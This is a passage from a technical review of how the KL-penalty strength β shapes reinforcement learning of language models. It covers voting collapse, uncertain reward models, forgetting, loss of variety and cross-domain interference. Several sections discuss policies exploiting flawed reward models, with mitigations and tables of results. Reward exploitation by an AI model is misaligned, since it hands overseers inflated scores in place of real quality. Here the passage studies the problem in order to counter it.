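The training used a KL penalty with β = 0.005, but the penalty pushed the drift into the answer tokens, where it did the most damage. Changing the reasoning incurs the penalty on many tokens, while the vote depends only on the few that state the answer. Suppose the reference model gives some answer 1% of the time. Making that answer certain adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.023, for a reward of up to 1. If a change in reasoning adds 50 nats, its penalty is 0.25. In the experiments, KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens.

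A stronger anchor would be a poor remedy here. For the 4.6 nats to carry a penalty of one full point, β would have to be about 0.22, and the penalty for the change in reasoning would then be 11 points. Ye and colleagues instead stop the answer tokens from contributing to the update, so the vote can only reinforce the reasoning that leads to an answer. They also refine the vote by asking the model to compare pairs of its solutions. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for plain voting and 43.9% for training with known answers. The plain-voting figure comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse.

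Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their normal weight was also stable, but half weight led to gradual decline and three-quarters weight led to rapid collapse. Using a larger, 14-billion-parameter model delayed the decline under plain voting but did not prevent it.

### Acting where the reward is unreliable

Similar remedies exist for reward models. The simplest lowers the score of any response that the reward model is unsure about. A developer can train several reward models and use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious reward is

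μ − σ² / (2β)

Suppose one response has a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.5 their cautious scores are 1.0 and 1.49, so the second response scores higher. At β = 5 they are 1.9 and about 1.5, so the first does. A weaker anchor calls for more caution about the reward because the policy can move further towards any mistake in it. Hahami and colleagues note that the β in this formula need not equal the anchor's, and that they tie the two for simplicity.

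The formula breaks down at the very small coefficients now common. At β = 0.001, a standard deviation of 0.1 across the reward models takes 5 points off the score, which can put it below the lowest score any of them gave. Using the exact formula instead of the normal approximation avoids this, but the result is then close to the lowest score. A variance estimated from five reward models also has a typical error of about 71%. Even a low variance doesn't guarantee a reliable score, because reward models that make the same mistake will agree. The paper reports no experiments.

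SignCert-PO, the method of Ono and colleagues, needs only one reward model. It asks how easily a small change in that model would turn a response from better than average into worse than average, or the reverse:

1. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. For each response, take its advantage and its features' distance from the group's average features.
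2. Divide the size of the advantage by that distance. The result, Δ, is the smallest change in the weights that would flip the advantage's sign.
3. Choose a threshold ε so that a set share of the batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has a Δ below it.
4. Multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ and update the policy as usual.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Their Δ values are 0.3 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 67% of its advantage. The second has its advantage multiplied by −0.67, so training makes it less likely even though its original advantage was positive. The adjustment targets responses that earn a high score by being unusual.

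The table shows win rates in percent against reference responses, as judged by a stronger reward model or by GPT-4.1 Nano. The baselines include an ensemble of reward models with a variance penalty.

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO variant | Best rival method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
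| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helps most where ordinary training severely exploits the reward, and barely helps elsewhere. The large gain in the first row also depends on when training stops. The GRPO variant peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, so stopping at the peak would have recovered most of the difference. But finding the peak requires a reliable measure of true quality during training, which developers often lack.

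Ono and colleagues also varied β for the smallest Pythia model on summaries. At 0.001, the true reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better, and at 0.01 its win rate was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% without it. SignCert-PO widened the range of β values that worked but did not remove the need for an anchor.

That reduces the need for a task-dependent β but doesn't eliminate it. A developer who discounts unreliable scores can probably use one β across several domains with learned rewards, because the correction already varies by response. The method doesn't extend to verifiers, which have no features or weights to perturb, so a run that mixes learned rewards and verifiers may still need two values of β. β may also need retuning even when the task stays the same. On summaries, the chosen value was 0.01 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1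 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

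## What drift from the reference costs in forgetting and lost variety

A policy can drift too far even when its reward is sound. It can lose skills that the reward doesn't measure, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also settle on one way of answering where the reference model had several. If drift does more of this damage on some tasks than on others, that is a reason to vary the anchor's strength by task, even where reward exploitation isn't a concern.

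### Distance on the new task predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models, some with GRPO and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. The GRPO runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

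As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old tasks.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train to convergence many times. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting on the clothing task each measure of change explains.

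| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The divergence with the two models swapped predicts forgetting best, but the usual divergence is nearly as good. A developer can therefore get a warning of forgetting by measuring the divergence on prompts in the training batch, without testing old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distance from the reference model mattered more than the algorithm.

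In the language-model runs, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. That fit is good enough to support keeping drift small. But to set β by domain, a developer would also need to know how much forgetting a nat of divergence causes in each domain, and that amount could vary widely even with this fit.

### Why training on the model's own samples stays close

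In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from its own responses and from mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that learned only from the model's own correct responses stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did. A method that learned from other models' correct and incorrect responses drifted away, as supervised fine-tuning did. Learning from its own responses, rather than from mistakes, therefore kept the model close to its starting point.

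Shenfeld and colleagues' theory explains why. Discarding the reference model's failed responses and keeping the rest in the same proportions gives the policy closest to the reference among those that always pass. The ideal policy approaches this one as β nears zero. For a prompt with a 10% pass rate, it is 2.3 nats from the reference. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training, treated as repeated rounds of filtering and refitting, converges to the closest always-passing policy that the network can represent.

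This somewhat supports setting β to zero for verifiable rewards. But "close" here means closer to the reference than supervised fine-tuning, and long reasoning runs can still drift hundreds of nats. The argument also depends on many policies being equally good, so that training can stop at a nearby one. With a graded reward, such as a reward model's score, a slightly better response may always exist further from the reference.

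### Chat training after mathematics

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, tests a graded reward of this kind. The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics for 200 steps, then on chat for 600 or 800 steps, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. Without a penalty, chat scores rose, but the mathematics average fell by 91% for the smallest model, 40% for the middle model and 20% for the largest. All three models learned from their own samples, so training on a model's own samples isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

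Some of the chat gain may come from exploiting the reward, since the smallest model finished with the highest score. The team had another language model rate 240 responses without seeing their reward scores. Its preferences matched the reward model's in 75% of non-tied comparisons, so the reward had some connection to quality.

The team's remedy, CoKL, applies the anchor only to correct responses. The KL divergence of a whole policy splits into three parts: the change in the pass rate, the change in proportions among correct responses, and the change in proportions among incorrect ones. An ordinary penalty restrains all three. CoKL keeps only the part for correct responses,

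KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ )

where the plus sign means that only correct responses count, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 6% of the time and by method B 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. The table compares two policies that always succeed.

| Policy after training | Ordinary KL (nats) | CoKL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A 75%, B 25% | 2.53 | 0 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 2.77 | 0.60 |

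Most of the ordinary penalty comes from the improvement itself, and nearly abandoning method B adds little to it. CoKL penalises only the loss of method B. In theory, the best policy under CoKL passes every time, whatever the value of β, provided the reference model can solve the problem at all.

In the chat stage, the team mixed prompts from a set of 512 mathematics problems into training and applied the anchor, a KL penalty, only to those prompts. The next table shows average mathematics accuracy in percent, then the chat reward.

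| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| Then chat, no penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Then chat, usual KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Then chat, swapped KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Then chat, swapped KL on correct responses | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
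| Then chat, CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Most of the protection comes from rehearsing mathematics under the swapped divergence. CoKL's narrower target mainly helps the smallest model learn chat and makes almost no difference at 4 billion parameters. The usual KL penalty did worse than no penalty on the largest model, but the team had chosen every method's coefficient on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the coefficient for the usual KL may not have suited the larger one.

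The experiment shows that a developer can protect a skill by anchoring the policy on prompts that use it, even when the training task has a β of zero. Doing this with CoKL made the first training step take 58% longer than with plain GRPO. The experiment doesn't show what an ordinary anchor on the chat prompts would have done.

### Why variety disappears

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss of variety in a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A one-layer transformer had to write a path between two points in a network of 100 points, and earned a reward only if the path was valid. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but it wrote fewer and fewer different valid paths, until it wrote only one per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs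 then fell too.

They prove that, on average, the policy keeps moving away from an even spread over the valid steps after it has stopped making mistakes. Suppose two next steps are equally good and equally likely. The model samples one and succeeds, and the update raises that step's probability to 73%. If it had sampled the other, that one would now be at 73%. Each step's probability still averages 50% over the two outcomes, but in either case the policy now favors one step, and the reward does nothing to restore the balance.

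This seems to contradict the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, in which correct responses keep their proportions as far as the network allows. But their theorem describes ideal rounds of filtering and refitting, whereas a real update uses only a few samples. The result for planning also doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which stops learning from a prompt when every response in the group passes, so the narrowing has to happen earlier, while some responses still fail.

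With a penalty of strength β, Wang and colleagues find that training settles where each next step either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

base probability · exp( chance that the step belongs to a valid path / β )

This applies the earlier solution to single steps. Suppose β is 0.25, two steps always lead to a valid path and a third never does. The formula multiplies each good step's probability by about 55 before renormalizing. If the base model gives the good steps 45% each, the policy picks one of them 99.8% of the time. If it gives them 1% each, that falls to 53%. The two good steps stay equally likely in both cases, but preserving that variety reduces accuracy far more when the base model is weak.

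Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and can hinder learning when it is weak. They suggest that this explains why other work on the penalty has found conflicting results. In their experiments, a stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered training accuracy. However, the formula depends on how capable the model is at a particular step, which can vary from one prompt to the next. This supports setting β by starting pass rate more than by domain. It may also be why knowing whether a model was base or tuned predicted so little when runs with and without a penalty were compared. How much accuracy to give up also depends on whether users draw several responses, as when success is measured over k tries.

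### The direction of the divergence

A larger β is a clumsy way to preserve variety, because the usual KL divergence increases only slightly when the model loses a rare response. For example, if the reference model uses one correct method 90% of the time and another 10%, training can make the second method rarer with little increase in the divergence.

| Share of the second method | KL(π ‖ π_ref) (nats) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) (nats) |
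|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.11 | infinite |

With the usual divergence, β would have to be about 1 for the complete loss of the second method to reduce the objective by even 0.1 points. The swapped divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so its penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of producing one of them approaches zero.

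*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes DPH-RL, a method that replaces the usual KL term with other f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. The paper reports that this reduces forgetting and the loss of variety while using about as much compute as GRPO. One version needs no reference model during training and performs about as well as the version that does. But the method still depends on what the base model can do, and the base model has fewer good responses to preserve on harder data sets.

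Two tasks can therefore seem to need different values of β when they need a different divergence. A developer who wants to preserve variety on one task may gain more by changing the direction of the penalty than by raising its strength.

### Shared weights carry drift between domains

Training on any domain updates the same weights, so a separate β for each domain doesn't stop drift in one domain from affecting the others. How much this matters depends on how strongly the domains interfere.

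*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training a model in one domain did little harm to its performance in others. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train a separate model for 400 steps in each of mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. Across nine benchmarks, the largest fall outside a model's own domain was 0.7 points. Some skills improved without direct training. For example, training on mathematics raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 43% to 58%.

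A sixth model, trained on all five domains together for 1,000 steps, beat the mathematics specialist on both mathematics benchmarks and scored about 2 points lower than the programming specialist on programming. But averages can hide opposite changes on individual problems. Mixed training raised the success rate on one competition problem from the mathematics specialist's 5% to 55%, and lowered it on another from 81% to 58%.

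The domains use many of the same weights. In one middle layer, each specialist changed roughly 30% of the weights. For any two specialists, 45% to 48% of the weights changed by either were changed by both, compared with 18% if the weights had been chosen at random. The changes to shared weights pointed in slightly similar directions on average, which may explain why they did so little harm.

Mixed training did much more damage to a skill that none of the nine benchmarks measured. The team asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. The fine-tuned model averaged 83% on this test and the mixed model 58%. On instruction following, the score fell from 72% to 28%. Combining the specialists instead, by merging weights or by distillation, kept the average above 80%. Benchmarks for the trained domains can therefore miss much of the damage from drift.

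Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, found more conflict. They trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 prompts in each of three domains, using DAPO, whose original recipe has no KL penalty. The table shows average scores after training on one domain and after training on several in sequence.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
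| Chat | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Instructions, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Instructions, then chat, then mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |

Most of the losses from training on a single domain are about 1 point, which is within the noise for chat. The clearest damage comes from chat training, which lowered mathematics performance by 1.9 points on its own and by 4.6 points after the instruction stage. Chat training also damaged mathematics performance in the CoKL experiments. *To Mix or To Merge* had no chat domain and used only rule-based rewards, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If one domain needs a stronger anchor to protect the others, chat with a learned reward is the most likely candidate, although none of these experiments varied β on chat prompts.

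Zhang and colleagues reduce the conflict by changing the weight updates directly:

1. After each stage, find the main directions in which that stage changed the weights.
2. In later stages, split every update into parts that follow those directions, parts that oppose them and the remainder.
3. Multiply the parts that follow by 1.2 and the parts that oppose by 0.2, and leave the remainder alone.

With this rule, scores on earlier domains fell by 0.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 points when the opposing parts stayed at full strength. The result comes from a single seed, but the rule adds less than 1% to computing time and, unlike a coefficient for each domain, acts on the shared weights.

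### When shared parameters defeat the anchor

Interference can also stop the anchor itself from working. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward meant to discourage guessing. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right.

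If every prompt had its own free parameter, an ordinary KL penalty would work well. Each prompt's log-odds of answering would settle at

starting log-odds + (expected reward for answering) / β

Suppose the model starts out answering 88% of the time and β is 0.1. On a question that it gets right 90% of the time, the average reward for answering is 0.45, and the probability of answering rises to 99.8%, as it should. On a question that it gets right 20% of the time, the average reward is −3.4, and the model stops answering, which is also the right outcome.

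Now suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds for both questions. The average reward for answering is −1.475, so the model answers about three times in a million, even on the question it usually gets right. A larger β would make it answer both questions more often, but no value makes it answer one and decline the other. A separate β for each question doesn't help either, because only the average of the two affects the shared parameter.

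A real model can tell the two questions apart to some extent, but Che and colleagues show that it may learn to do so too late. The pull of the reward and the pull of the anchor are both proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. In the example, the anchor pulls 56 times more weakly at p = 0.1% than at 50%, although the policy is much further from the reference model. Because both pulls weaken together, the model can stay silent for a very long time. The swapped divergence would prevent this, because its penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero.

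They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with short factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward from the questions it usually got wrong but kept the KL penalty, and the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three seeds. So the reward on questions the model usually got wrong had made it decline questions it could usually answer.

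A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, because the team had chosen the questions so that answering everything would lose points, and because answering or declining was a choice between two tokens. The two groups also belonged to the same domain, so a β for each domain would have treated them alike.

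### What this means for a single global limit

The argument for one β starts from a limit on the average KL divergence across the training prompts. That average can stay low while the policy loses a skill. If a model at first answers 88% of one type of prompt and declines the rest, then learns to decline all of them, it has moved only 2.1 nats on those prompts. If they make up 5% of the mix, the average rises by about 0.1 nats, and a controller with a target of several nats would hardly change β.

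The average also leaves out any skill that has no prompts in the training mix, such as mathematics during the chat stage. Raising β on the training prompts protects such a skill only indirectly, by slowing all learning. A more direct method is to keep a fixed set of prompts for each skill that matters, and to measure and limit drift on each set separately. Each limit has its own multiplier, so the single β becomes one coefficient for the training mix and one for each protected skill. The extra coefficients depend on which skills the developer wants to keep, and these may differ from the domains in training.

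But a developer can't list every skill in advance. Few would have thought to protect a model's ability to judge its own reasoning, which suffered most in *To Mix or To Merge*. For unlisted skills, drift on the training prompts is still the best available warning, because it predicted forgetting on unrelated benchmarks in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. This gives developers a reason to keep measuring the overall distance from the reference model even when β is zero, and to measure it from the original model if the run resets its reference.
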